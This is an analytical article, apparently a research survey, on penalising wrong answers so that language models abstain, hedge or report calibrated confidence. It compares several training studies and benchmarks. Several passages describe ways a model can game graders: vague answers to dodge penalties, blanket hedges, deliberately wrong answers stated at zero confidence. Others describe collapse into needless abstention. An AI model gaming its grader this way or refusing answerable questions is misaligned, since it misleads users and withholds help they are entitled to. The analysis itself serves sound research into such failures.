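Suppose a model replies eight times to one question and gives two right answers, four wrong answers and two abstentions. Under accuracy-only grading, the average score is 0.25. Wrong answers and abstentions both score 0, so training doesn't favor one over the other. With a three-way reward and L = 1, each wrong answer scores −1 and the average is (2 − 4)/8 = −0.25. An abstention still scores 0, which is above this average, so training makes abstentions more likely, along with right answers. If the model had instead given four right answers,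 two wrong answers and two abstentions, the average would have been 0.25, and training would have made abstaining on that question less likely.

In general, training encourages the model to abstain on a question when the share of its answers that are right is below the confidence threshold, L/(1 + L). The model never has to state its confidence, because the scores reflect how often it succeeds.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, on CRAG, a set of factual questions. In the main experiment, the model also received web pages that might contain the answer. The table shows the results as shares of all test questions. They varied the points for abstaining and kept an error at −1, so the values of L are converted from their scoring.

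| Training reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Accuracy only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way, L = 1/3 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Three-way, L = 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Three-way, L = 3 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

This experiment has the comparison group that the study by Shi and colleagues lacked. The accuracy-only and three-way versions used the same questions and method, and differed only in the score for abstaining. The accuracy-only version nearly eliminated abstention and the three-way version tripled it, which is good evidence that the reward caused the difference.

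Compared with accuracy-only training, training with L = 1 lowered the rate of right answers by 3.7 points and the rate of wrong answers by 20.1 points, a loss of 0.18 right answers for each error avoided. The L = 1 version still gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the original model.

Wei and colleagues conclude that zero is the best score for an abstention, but their main measure subtracts one point per error, which favors the model trained with L = 1. If each error instead subtracts 3 points, the model trained with L = 3 scores about 3 points per hundred questions, compared with −2 for the model trained with L = 1. Raising L from 1 to 3 lost 1.7 right answers for each additional error avoided, so it is worthwhile only where an error does more harm than losing 1.7 right answers.

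### How a model can learn to abstain on everything

Suppose a model gets 30% of its answers right when training begins, and the penalty for a wrong answer is L = 1. Answering scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average and abstaining scores 0, so the model initially does better by abstaining. Practice might have raised its accuracy to 60%, and answering would then have scored 0.2 on average. But a model that always abstains gets no practice at answering, so it may never reach that accuracy.

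Once the model abstains almost all the time, few of its replies provide a training signal. If it attempts an answer only 1% of the time and replies to each question eight times, about 92% of the groups contain only abstentions. Every reply in such a group gets the same score, so none is above or below average and the model doesn't change. Most of the remaining groups contain a single wrong answer, which pushes the model further towards abstaining. Accuracy-only training doesn't have this problem, because a wrong answer never scores less than an abstention.

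Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) give an example of this collapse in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They trained two small open models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on about 8,000 questions and tested them on about 100. The questions in the table come from MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, while the reward for abstaining varied from −0.5 to 0.3. If that reward is r, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2, equivalent to L = (1 + r)/(1 − r).

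| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent L | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6% | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.6 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0% |

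Before training, Granite was right on about 48% of the questions it answered, just below the 50% threshold for a penalty of L = 1. Training at that penalty cut its right answers to a third, and the next setting produced a model that never answered. Qwen started with better knowledge and kept answering. At the highest abstention reward, it lost about one right answer for each error avoided. That trade was worthwhile at the penalty of 1.86 used in training, but not quite at a penalty of 1.

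Jha and colleagues recommend abstention rewards from about −0.25 to 0.3. The table supports this range only for the stronger model, since Granite collapsed within it. With roughly 100 test questions, differences of a few points could be due to chance. Qwen trained with L = 1 scored about 29 points per hundred questions at that penalty, down from 38 before training, so there is no sign that this setting helped.

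A faulty grader can cause the same collapse. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a rule-based program, the trained model got 3.6% of the questions wrong and essentially none right, and abstained on the rest. They attribute this to the program's inability to judge answers in context. If a model is right 60% of the time but the grader rejects half of its right answers because of their wording, it appears right only 30% of the time. At L = 1, the model will learn to abstain on questions it can answer.

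Some models have the opposite problem and never learn to abstain. On competition mathematics, Granite answered "I don't know" 0.03% of the time before training. GRPO can only strengthen replies that the model sometimes gives, so after training with a reward of −0.25, it never abstained. Its error rate still fell from 54% to 34%, because it became better at mathematics.

To get around this, Jha and colleagues first trained Granite to imitate example answers, 30% of which they had replaced at random with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the model got 35% of the mathematics problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. Compared with the original model, as they report, this halved the errors and lowered accuracy by about 10 points. But the version that never learned to abstain got 66% right and 34% wrong. Compared with that version, the cautious one got 31 points fewer right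 and 8 points fewer wrong, so it lost nearly 4 right answers for each error it avoided.

### Does a higher penalty just produce a more cautious model?

Mohamadi and colleagues tested a wider range of penalties. They had found that penalties in the prompt barely changed frontier models' behavior, and they wanted to know whether training would work better. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses the three-way reward with a separate training run for each value of L.

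Their first experiment used logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 puzzles, with penalties from 0 to 20. With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the test puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of L = 1, it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. The paper reports an error rate below 2% at this penalty, but a separate set of results, with 77.5% right and 19.5% abstained, suggests about 3%.

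In the run with L = 10, the model was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles after about 80 training steps. By step 300, it abstained on 10% of the easy puzzles and still on more than 95% of the hard ones. In the run with L = 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

That second result was a failure of training rather than a sensible response to the penalty. The model trained with L = 10 would score 0.56 points per puzzle even with a 20-point penalty for each error, whereas a model that always abstains scores 0. Both training runs started from the same model, so the run with the harsher penalty could have produced a much higher score than it did.

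Mohamadi and colleagues ran two further experiments on harder material. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on about 4,000 difficult competition mathematics problems and tested it on 2,538 others. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on 25,600 MedMCQA questions and tested it on 4,183. Both experiments use the model with L = 0 for comparison. For the medical questions, the shares of right answers and abstentions are calculated from the reported coverage and error rates.

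| Training penalty L | Mathematics: right / wrong / abstained | Medicine: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5 / 11.4 / 0.1% | 50.1 / 49.9 / 0.0% |
| 1 | 87.6 / 6.3 / 6.1% | 31.9 / 21.9 / 46.2% |
| 2 | 85.8 / 6.1 / 8.2% | 15.9 / 5.2 / 78.9% |
| 5 | 81.8 / 5.2 / 13.0% | 6.3 / 0.9 / 92.8% |
| 10 | 62.9 / 2.8 / 34.4% | Almost total abstention |

In mathematics, a penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and lost only about 0.17 right answers for each error avoided. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lost about 7 right answers for each further error avoided. These figures may be slightly too favorable, because the researchers used the same test problems to choose which saved version of each model to report.

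In medicine, training with a penalty of 1 lost about 0.65 right answers for each error avoided, and models trained with higher penalties rarely answered. Near-total abstention at a penalty of 10 was reasonable here, unlike in the logic puzzles. At that penalty, answering gains points on average only if the model is right more than 91% of the time. Even the model trained with a penalty of 5 was right on only 87% of the few questions it answered, so it would have lost points. A developer can't tell from the abstention rate alone whether training went wrong or the model is too inaccurate to gain points by answering. Scoring models trained at lower penalties under the higher one helps to distinguish these explanations.

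The medical model also responded much more to penalties used in training than to penalties only stated in the prompt. Before any training with penalties, raising the stated penalty for an error from 1 point to 5 slightly lowered its abstention rate, from 6.6% to 5.9%, when a higher penalty should have raised it. After training with those penalties, its abstention rates were 46% and 93%.

### Ways to avoid the collapse

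The simplest remedy is a smaller penalty. A model that is right 30% of the time gains by answering if L is below 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. At L = 0.25, it scores an average of 0.3 − 0.175 = 0.125 per answer. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, a penalty of one third removed many errors while keeping almost all the right answers. But Granite barely changed at an equivalent penalty of 0.6, and a small penalty can't make a model as cautious as a high-stakes setting requires.

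A developer can also train the model without the penalty first and add it later. Mohamadi and colleagues did this in their mathematics and medical experiments, starting with a short period in which a wrong answer scored 0. This period raised the medical model's accuracy from 32.9% to 48.0%, mainly because the model stopped running out of space before answering. At L = 1, answering every question would have scored an average of −0.34 points before this period and −0.04 after it. Raising the penalty gradually would extend this idea, but neither this study nor those by Wei and colleagues and Jha and colleagues tried it.

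Another approach bases the reward on whether the model can answer the question. Before training, Wei and colleagues had the model answer each training question 256 times. If every answer was wrong, they labeled the question as one the model could not answer and gave a full point for abstaining on it. This helped when the basic reward treated abstentions as errors, cutting the average error rate over four sets of questions from 47.7% to 38.3%. It did not help when added to the three-way reward, which already had an error rate of 18.8%. Wei and colleagues suggest that the labels become outdated because the questions the model can answer change during training. GRPO avoids this problem by remeasuring the model's success throughout training.

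A single model that adjusts to any penalty stated in the prompt would be more convenient than a separate model for each penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one on mathematics by choosing the penalty L at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 for each problem and stating it in the prompt. The model's abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

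A simple explanation for this weak response is that ignoring the stated penalty is a passable strategy and easier to learn than a different policy for each penalty. A model that ignores it gets the same average reward as if every error carried the average penalty of 3.6 points. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one that saw varying penalties. This is a problem for the plan to state a threshold in each question, since training directly on that format did not produce a model that followed it well.

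Mohamadi and colleagues also combined the separately trained mathematics models. The most cautious model tries each problem first, and whenever a model abstains, the next most cautious one tries. All five models together got 90.0% of problems right and 10.0% wrong, with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. That is close to the accuracy of a majority vote over 16 answers, with about a tenth as many attempts. Leaving out the model trained with no penalty gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong. But the model trained with L = 1 got 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong on its own, so combining the models did little to improve the balance between right answers and errors.

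### Rewarding honest confidence

A three-way reward requires the developer to choose L before training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid that choice by training a model to give an answer together with a confidence, q, between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward

R = a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error for probability forecasts. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. A wrong answer with 10% confidence earns only −0.01.

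If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

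This reward removes the trap described above. A model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.09 if it reports 30% confidence, and more if its accuracy improves. If it reports 90% confidence, its expected reward is −0.27. The expected reward is never negative when the model reports its confidence honestly, so it never has a reason to stop trying.

The reward can also be derived from the penalty scheme by averaging over thresholds. If an examiner picks a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, and a program gives the model's answer only when q is above t, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. This is the usual scheme multiplied by 1 − t. The average over all thresholds is q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one, and doubling these gives exactly the RLCR reward. The model therefore trains for every threshold at once, and it loses points if it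 overstates its confidence and answers where it should have abstained, or understates it and abstains where it should have answered.

Not every proper scoring rule would work. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding a point for a right answer fixes this for the Brier score. It doesn't fix it for the logarithmic score, another common rule, because there is no limit on how much that score can subtract. With natural logarithms, a model would still score better on average by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence than by making an honest attempt, unless its chance of being right was above about 65%.

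Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. Before training, they removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The model trained with RLCR answered 62.1% of the test questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for the model trained only for accuracy. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 3 percentage points with RLCR and 37 with accuracy-only training. The RLCR model's confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 69% of the time, while the other model's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing the two.

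Most of this improvement came from the reward, not from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues told the accuracy-only model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence, the gap shrank only from 37 points to 34. A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the accuracy-only model's answers were right, did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones on mathematics. Training a second model takes more compute, but it leaves the first one unchanged.

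RLCR doesn't reduce the error rate by itself, because the model still answers every question. About 38% of its answers on HotpotQA were wrong, but the confidence it attached to its answers was better calibrated. A user or a program has to decide which answers to trust.

Mohamadi and colleagues tested this division of labor on mathematics. They trained their own version of RLCR, withheld every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold, and compared the results with those of models trained for each penalty. The two approaches performed about equally at L = 0 and L = 1. At L = 10, the RLCR model got 42.7% right and 2.6% wrong, while the model trained for that penalty got 62.9% right and 2.8% wrong. At such a high threshold, small errors in confidence determine whether the program withholds a correct answer.

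The comparison is somewhat unfair to RLCR. Its results at thresholds of 67% and 83% were almost identical, which suggests that the model used only a few distinct confidence levels. Mohamadi and colleagues also applied the thresholds to the model's stated confidence without first correcting it against graded answers. Still, training for a known penalty seems to have an advantage when that penalty is very high. Training a model to state its confidence honestly is more flexible, since one model can serve users who want different thresholds.

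In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) combine the two ideas by training a model's confidence with proper scoring rules and having the model abstain when its confidence is below a threshold the user chooses. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and report that, on a hard mathematics test, it improved its ratio of right to wrong answers by more than GPT-5 did. However, Mohamadi and colleagues say that the version given its threshold in the prompt didn't adapt to it, which would match their own experience with stated penalties.

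### Does trained caution carry over to other tasks?

A model could lower its error rate by answering less, without getting better at recognizing what it doesn't know. Comparing it with a model that abstains at random can show whether this happened. Without the web pages, Wei and colleagues' Llama model originally got 40.1% of the CRAG questions right and 44.5% wrong. Training with L = 1 reduced its coverage from 85% to 55%. If it had dropped answers at random, it would have got about 26% right and 29% wrong. Instead, it got 38.7% right and 16.3% wrong, so it had learned to drop mostly wrong answers.

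This skill carried over to other short factual questions. On Natural Questions, which the model had not trained on, errors fell from 49.2% to 30.9% while correct answers stayed at about 44%. This result is evidence against the strongest form of Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that learned abstention depends on familiar cues, although the Natural Questions set is fairly similar to the training questions.

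School mathematics is a better test of whether caution causes needless abstention, because models usually get it right. The reward-trained Llama model had learned to be selective rather than generally reluctant to answer. On GSM8K, it abstained on only 2.7% of problems, while its errors fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and its right answers rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%. Wei and colleagues also tested R-Tuning, which trains a model to imitate "I don't know" answers to questions it previously got wrong. After R-Tuning on factual questions, the model abstained on 91.3% of the mathematics problems and got only 2.4% right.

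To check which questions their models declined, Mohamadi and colleagues gave the same questions to the model trained with no penalty, which almost always answers. On the mathematics problems that the L = 1 model usually declined, the unpenalized model was right only 33.6% of the time, compared with 88.5% overall. The gap was smaller on two medical tests, at 37.6% compared with 50.1% on the first and 36.0% compared with 52.5% on the second, which had much longer questions. The penalized models had learned, to some extent, which questions they were likely to get wrong, but in medicine they also withheld many answers that would have been right.

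The written reasoning on the logic puzzles suggests that the model made some abstentions more because of the effort required than because it didn't know the answer. In 59% of the 44 abstentions that Mohamadi and colleagues examined, the model mentioned the time or length of the task. On one puzzle, the unpenalized model was right every time, while the L = 10 model abstained in 72% of its attempts. In one of those attempts, the L = 10 model followed the same reasoning as the unpenalized model but stopped just before the solution. A high penalty can thus teach a model to give up early on problems it could solve.

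Confidence training also carries over to new kinds of questions, but less completely. On six kinds that the RLCR model had not trained on, its stated confidence was off by an average of 21 percentage points. This was half the original model's error, but still large enough to make a strict threshold unreliable. For some of these questions, the model also gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

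Wu and colleagues report transfer between more distant subjects, from mathematics to the obscure facts in SimpleQA. Their small model's calibration error on SimpleQA was similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it knew far fewer of the answers. That is encouraging, but calibration error alone doesn't show whether the model could tell its few right answers from its wrong ones.

All these tests use questions with a single short answer that a grader can check, but long answers are harder to grade. If a reply contains 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 36%. If a single false claim makes the whole reply count as wrong, a penalty of L = 1 would favor abstaining, even though the reply is 95% accurate on average. A grader would have to score the claims separately, and the model could then gain by leaving out useful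 details. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains models for both short and long answers, which is more direct than hoping that a habit learned on short questions will carry over.

Neither the three-way reward experiments nor RLCR tested whether trained caution carries over to long answers, open-ended chat or tool use. Wei and colleagues did give their models web pages, but the models didn't decide when to search. A model with a search tool can look things up, but a reward that covers only answering and abstaining doesn't encourage it to search when it lacks an answer. In chat, many requests have no reference answer, so a grader can't easily tell an error from a reasonable reply. The experiments therefore support training with moderate penalties for short factual questions and mathematics, mostly in models with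 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They don't show whether a chatbot trained this way would invent fewer details in a long reply or just write shorter replies.

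## Is there a useful response between a wrong answer and no answer?

A model that is uncertain can do more than assert an answer or refuse to give one. It can offer a guess labeled as a guess, answer only the part it is confident about, respond with a clarifying question, or look the answer up. The objection that penalties would only make models less helpful overlooks these options. Any of them may help more than "I don't know", but whether a penalty encourages them depends on how the grader scores them.

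### One question, nine replies

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA and instructions for the language model that grades the answers. Kalai and colleagues used the same instructions in *Nature*. The instructions include sample replies to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, Malia and Sasha. The table paraphrases nine of these replies and adds the points each would earn under accuracy-only grading and with an error penalty of L = 3.

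| Reply | Grade | Accuracy only | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malia and Sasha | Correct | 1 | 1 |
| Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure | Correct | 1 | 1 |
| He has no children | Incorrect | 0 | −3 |
| One may be called James, but please check | Incorrect | 0 | −3 |
| Malia | Incorrect | 0 | −3 |
| He has two; one is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other | Not attempted | 0 | 0 |
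| Which Obama do you mean? | Not attempted | 0 | 0 |
| I can't answer without searching the web, but he has two | Not attempted | 0 | 0 |
| I don't know | Not attempted | 0 | 0 |

Hedging does not change the score. A wrong guess loses 3 points and a right answer earns 1, with or without a warning. Even *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), a study of hedging, still counts a hedged wrong statement as incorrect.

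The grades also discourage partial answers. Suppose a model doesn't know the names of Obama's children but is 95% sure that he has two. Adding this number to "I don't know" earns nothing if it is right and loses 3 points if it is wrong, for an average loss of 0.15. The grading instructions mark as incorrect a reply that admits not knowing the names but gives the number of children as three. A model trained on these scores would do best to say only "I don't know", which is the unhelpful behavior that critics fear.

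Small changes in the grading instructions can also move a reply from one category to another. A SimpleQA grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026) counts incomplete answers as incorrect, and answers too vague to make a factual claim as not attempted. Under that wording, the reply that names only Malia and admits it is incomplete could score −3 instead of 0.

Kalai and colleagues criticize accuracy-only grading for giving no credit to answers that express uncertainty, omit dubious details or ask for clarification. Their three-way scheme, which they acknowledge is a simplification, does not penalize some of these replies but still gives them no credit.

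A fourth category could give credit for hedging. Suppose a plain answer earns 1 if right and −3 if wrong, as before, an abstention earns 0, and a hedged answer earns 0.5 if right and −0.5 if wrong. If the model has probability p of being right, a hedged answer earns p − 0.5 on average and a plain one earns 4p − 3. The model should then abstain below 50%, hedge between 50% and about 83%, and answer plainly above that. At 70%, for example, hedging earns 0.2 points on average, while answering plainly loses 0.2. The scheme also discourages needless hedging, since a model that is 95% sure earns 0.80 on average by answering plainly and only 0.45 by hedging.

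Such a scheme needs a grader that treats hedged answers fairly. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that language models acting as judges were biased against hedged answers. Human judges were almost equally accurate on answers in neutral or emphatic wording (87.3%) and on hedged ones (87.0%). To prevent this bias, SimpleQA's instructions state that hedging is permissible. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues checked 300 grades by hand and disagreed with only two, but they don't report how many of the 300 answers contained hedges.

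### Why matching confidence isn't enough

Another option is to drop the categories and score only how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. That would give a perfect score to the always-wrong model described earlier, which states 0% confidence every time. Kalai and colleagues point out that withholding such answers would often be better, particularly from users who ignore low-confidence warnings.

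Scores designed for hedged language can have the same weakness. *MetaFaith* (2025) divides a reply into separate assertions and compares how decisive each one sounds with the model's confidence in it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is

F = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|.

Its example is the reply "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which contains a firm assertion and a hedged one. Suppose decisiveness and confidence are both 1 for the first assertion, but 0.5 and 0.9 for the second. The gaps are then 0 and 0.4, the second because "possibly" understates the model's confidence in the date. They average 0.2, so the reply scores 0.8.

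This formula doesn't measure whether the assertions are true, so a model that invented dates could score 1 as long as its wording matched its low confidence. Such a measure can supplement a score for right and wrong answers but not replace it. The reward that Damani and colleagues used in training avoids this problem by adding a point for a correct answer.

### Do hedging words mean anything to the model?

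Giving credit for hedges also requires knowing what they mean. A model might use "perhaps" differently from people, but this would matter less if it always used the word at the same level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models are this consistent, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They had each model answer the same question several times and measured its confidence in a sentence by the share of the other answers that didn't contradict that sentence. They then averaged this confidence over all sentences containing a given hedge.

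The average confidence that went with each hedge was fairly stable within one set of questions but less so across sets. For GPT-5, a hedge's average differed from the model's confidence in individual sentences by 11 percentage points on new questions from the same set, and by 26 points on questions from other sets. The same hedge also tended to go with higher confidence on sets where the model was more accurate. A user who had learned how much confidence "likely" indicates in GPT-5's answers about history couldn't assume that it indicates the same in medicine.

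Gemini 3.1 Pro looked better on this measure, with gaps of 8 and 12 points, but its hedges were also hard to tell apart. Within a set of questions, the standard deviation of their average confidence was only about 8% of the mean.

Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from one set to the next, but much of that agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it hardly changed for the small Qwen3-1.7B. On this evidence, a grader could give some weight to whether a model hedged, as in the four-category scheme above, but not to fine distinctions such as "probably" versus "possibly".

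Their measure of confidence actually measures consistency. A model that repeats the same misconception every time counts as confident, so even a perfectly faithful model would state it without a hedge.

There are at least two ways to make hedges more reliable. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains models to choose hedges that fit their own uncertainty, based on psycholinguistic studies of the probability ranges people associate with each hedge. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) adjusts the wording after the model has answered, using a separate estimate of confidence. It reports better results than prompting alone, but the wording can't be better calibrated than the estimate behind it. The most robust estimate it tested also requires the model to answer each question several times.

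### Asking and searching

A clarifying question is most useful when the user's question has more than one meaning. Suppose a question has two equally likely meanings, and the model would be right 90% of the time if it knew which one the user meant. If it picks one and answers, it is right 45% of the time, and with L = 1 it scores 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 on average. If it asks first, it scores 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 on average, or 0.60 after subtracting, say, 0.2 points for the delay.

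A test that ends after the first reply scores a clarifying question 0, the same as "I don't know". This does little harm on SimpleQA, whose questions are meant to have only one possible answer. For example, the question writers had to specify "which city" or "which company" rather than ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met. Replying "Which Obama?" to such a question would only avoid answering it. A fair test of clarifying questions would need ambiguous questions and a real or simulated user to reply to the model.

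A penalty for wrong answers can also make searching more valuable. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right from memory and a 95% chance after a web search. With accuracy-only grading, the search adds 0.35 points. With a penalty of L = 1, answering from memory earns an average of 0.20 points and answering after a search earns 0.90, so the search adds 0.70. With L = 3, the model should abstain if it can't search, and searching adds 0.80. The penalty gives developers more reason to train models to search, provided that the test allows it and the gain justifies the extra resources.

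Search works very well on short factual questions. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search reached 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA, close to the maximum for a test in which about 3% of the reference answers may be wrong. But some questions will remain unanswerable, such as those about unpublished birthdays, and a model still has to abstain on them.

### What search leaves unsolved

Longer answers are harder to repair with search. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested this with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The models had instructions to cite sources for their factual claims.

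An automated judge then picked out claims, searched for the cited sources, and read the full text where it could. A claim counted as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or the source didn't fully support the claim. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 conversations in each field except coding and checked up to five claims per reply. For coding, they used all 200 conversations and counted a whole reply as a hallucination if it contained, for example, a software package or function that doesn't exist.

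Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. Each figure averages rates from three fields, measured per checked claim, with a rate from coding, measured per reply. A true claim with a wrong or inadequate citation also counts as a hallucination, so these aren't rates of false statements. On a sample of research claims, the judge agreed with human annotators 97.0% of the time about whether the reference was right and 87.9% of the time about whether the source supported the claim.

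The benefit of search varied widely by field. Opus 4.5's hallucination rate fell from 84.0% to 29.6% on research questions and from 85.6% to 29.2% on medical guidelines, but only from 44.8% to 33.0% on legal cases. In coding it rose slightly, from 25.7% to 29.0%. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search cut the coding rate from 32.2% to 15.8% but didn't help with legal cases.

For research questions only, Fan and colleagues report separately how often the reference was wrong and how often the source didn't support the claim. The two groups overlap, since a source that doesn't exist can't support anything. Subtracting the claims with a wrong reference from all hallucinated claims leaves those that cite a real source but aren't supported by it. The table shows both as shares of the checked claims.

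| Model | Invented or incorrect reference | Real reference that doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 46.2% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the wrong references for both models. It halved the unsupported claims for Opus 4.5 and hardly changed them for GPT-5.2. (According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, Opus 4.5's content errors "fell much less" than its reference errors. This is true in proportion but not in percentage points, because the content figure starts much higher and includes most of the invented references.)

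One explanation is that many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. Claude also cited more encyclopedias and GPT cited more research papers, which may explain part of the difference between them.

An unsupported citation is a serious problem for a penalty, because the reply looks well researched and a grader that checks only whether the source exists will pass it. Penalizing unsupported claims would encourage the model to read the source or to say that it had seen only the abstract. But the grader would have to read the source too, so this penalty would take much more work to apply than one on SimpleQA.

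Errors can also spread through a conversation. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn appeared again later. Saying "I need to check that" in the first turn can prevent several errors, though a test that uses single questions would count only one of them.

Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions, and the models abstained much more often than in their long replies. They abstained fairly often when asked about invented artworks and papers, but tended to make up answers about real, little-known ones. So a model that admits ignorance on short questions about nonexistent things may still invent details in a long answer about an obscure subject.

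### Vagueness as a way around the penalty

A penalty for errors can reward vaguer answers. In one example from SimpleQA's grading instructions, the correct answer is 120,000 citations. The instructions count "100k" as incorrect, but "around 100k" and "more than 50k" as not attempted. With an error penalty of L = 3, a model would therefore score 3 points higher by answering "around 100k" instead of "100k".

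Exempting hedged wrong answers from the penalty could let models guess without risk again. The grading instructions allow hedging in a right answer, so a grader would probably accept "around 120k" as correct. If a model had a 40% chance of naming the right figure, adding "around" to its guess would then earn it 0.40 points on average, while a plain guess would lose it 1.40. About 15% of SimpleQA's answers are numbers, so a model that learned to do this could raise its penalized score without knowing more or judging its knowledge better.

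Another risk is that a model could attach "I may be wrong" to every answer, leaving users unable to tell which answers to doubt. Under SimpleQA's rules, this would neither raise nor lower the model's score. A rule that reduced the penalty for hedged errors but still gave full credit for hedged right answers would reward it, so a right answer has to earn less credit when it is hedged.

Measures that ignore unanswered questions have a similar flaw. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports accuracy on attempted questions as a secondary measure and notes that this measure "incentivizes hedging", where hedging means not attempting a question. A model could score 100% by correctly answering only the question it was surest of.

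Long answers leave more room for vagueness. "Treatment depends on the patient's condition" is hard to get wrong and of little use. In HalluHard, hedges and expressions of uncertainty are left out when claims are extracted from legal replies, so a model could keep a doubtful claim from being checked by hedging it. Fan and colleagues check a fixed number of claims from each reply so that a model can't improve its rate just by making fewer claims, but it can still make safer, more general ones.

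Scoring each claim separately and adding up the points handles this better. Suppose one reply makes ten specific claims, nine right and one wrong, and another makes three safe claims, all right. If each right claim earns one point and each wrong claim loses L points, the safe reply scores 3, while the detailed reply scores 8 at L = 1, 6 at L = 3 and 0 at L = 9. Leaving out a detail then raises the model's expected score only when the detail's chance of being right is below the threshold. The grader must also give no points for claims that don't help answer the question, or the model could raise its score by padding.

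It is unclear whether penalties have made any model vaguer, because the training experiments tested only short answers. HalluHard offers some indirect evidence that developers can reduce errors without making answers vaguer, though it didn't involve penalties. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning and 25.7% at its highest reasoning setting, where it also made more checkable claims and cited 920 different references instead of 647.

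### Who sets the threshold?

Every scoring scheme sets a threshold for answering, even if its designers don't mention one. SimpleQA's original summary score, the F-score, is an example. With c correct answers, i incorrect answers and n unanswered questions, it is

F = 2c/(2c + 2i + n).

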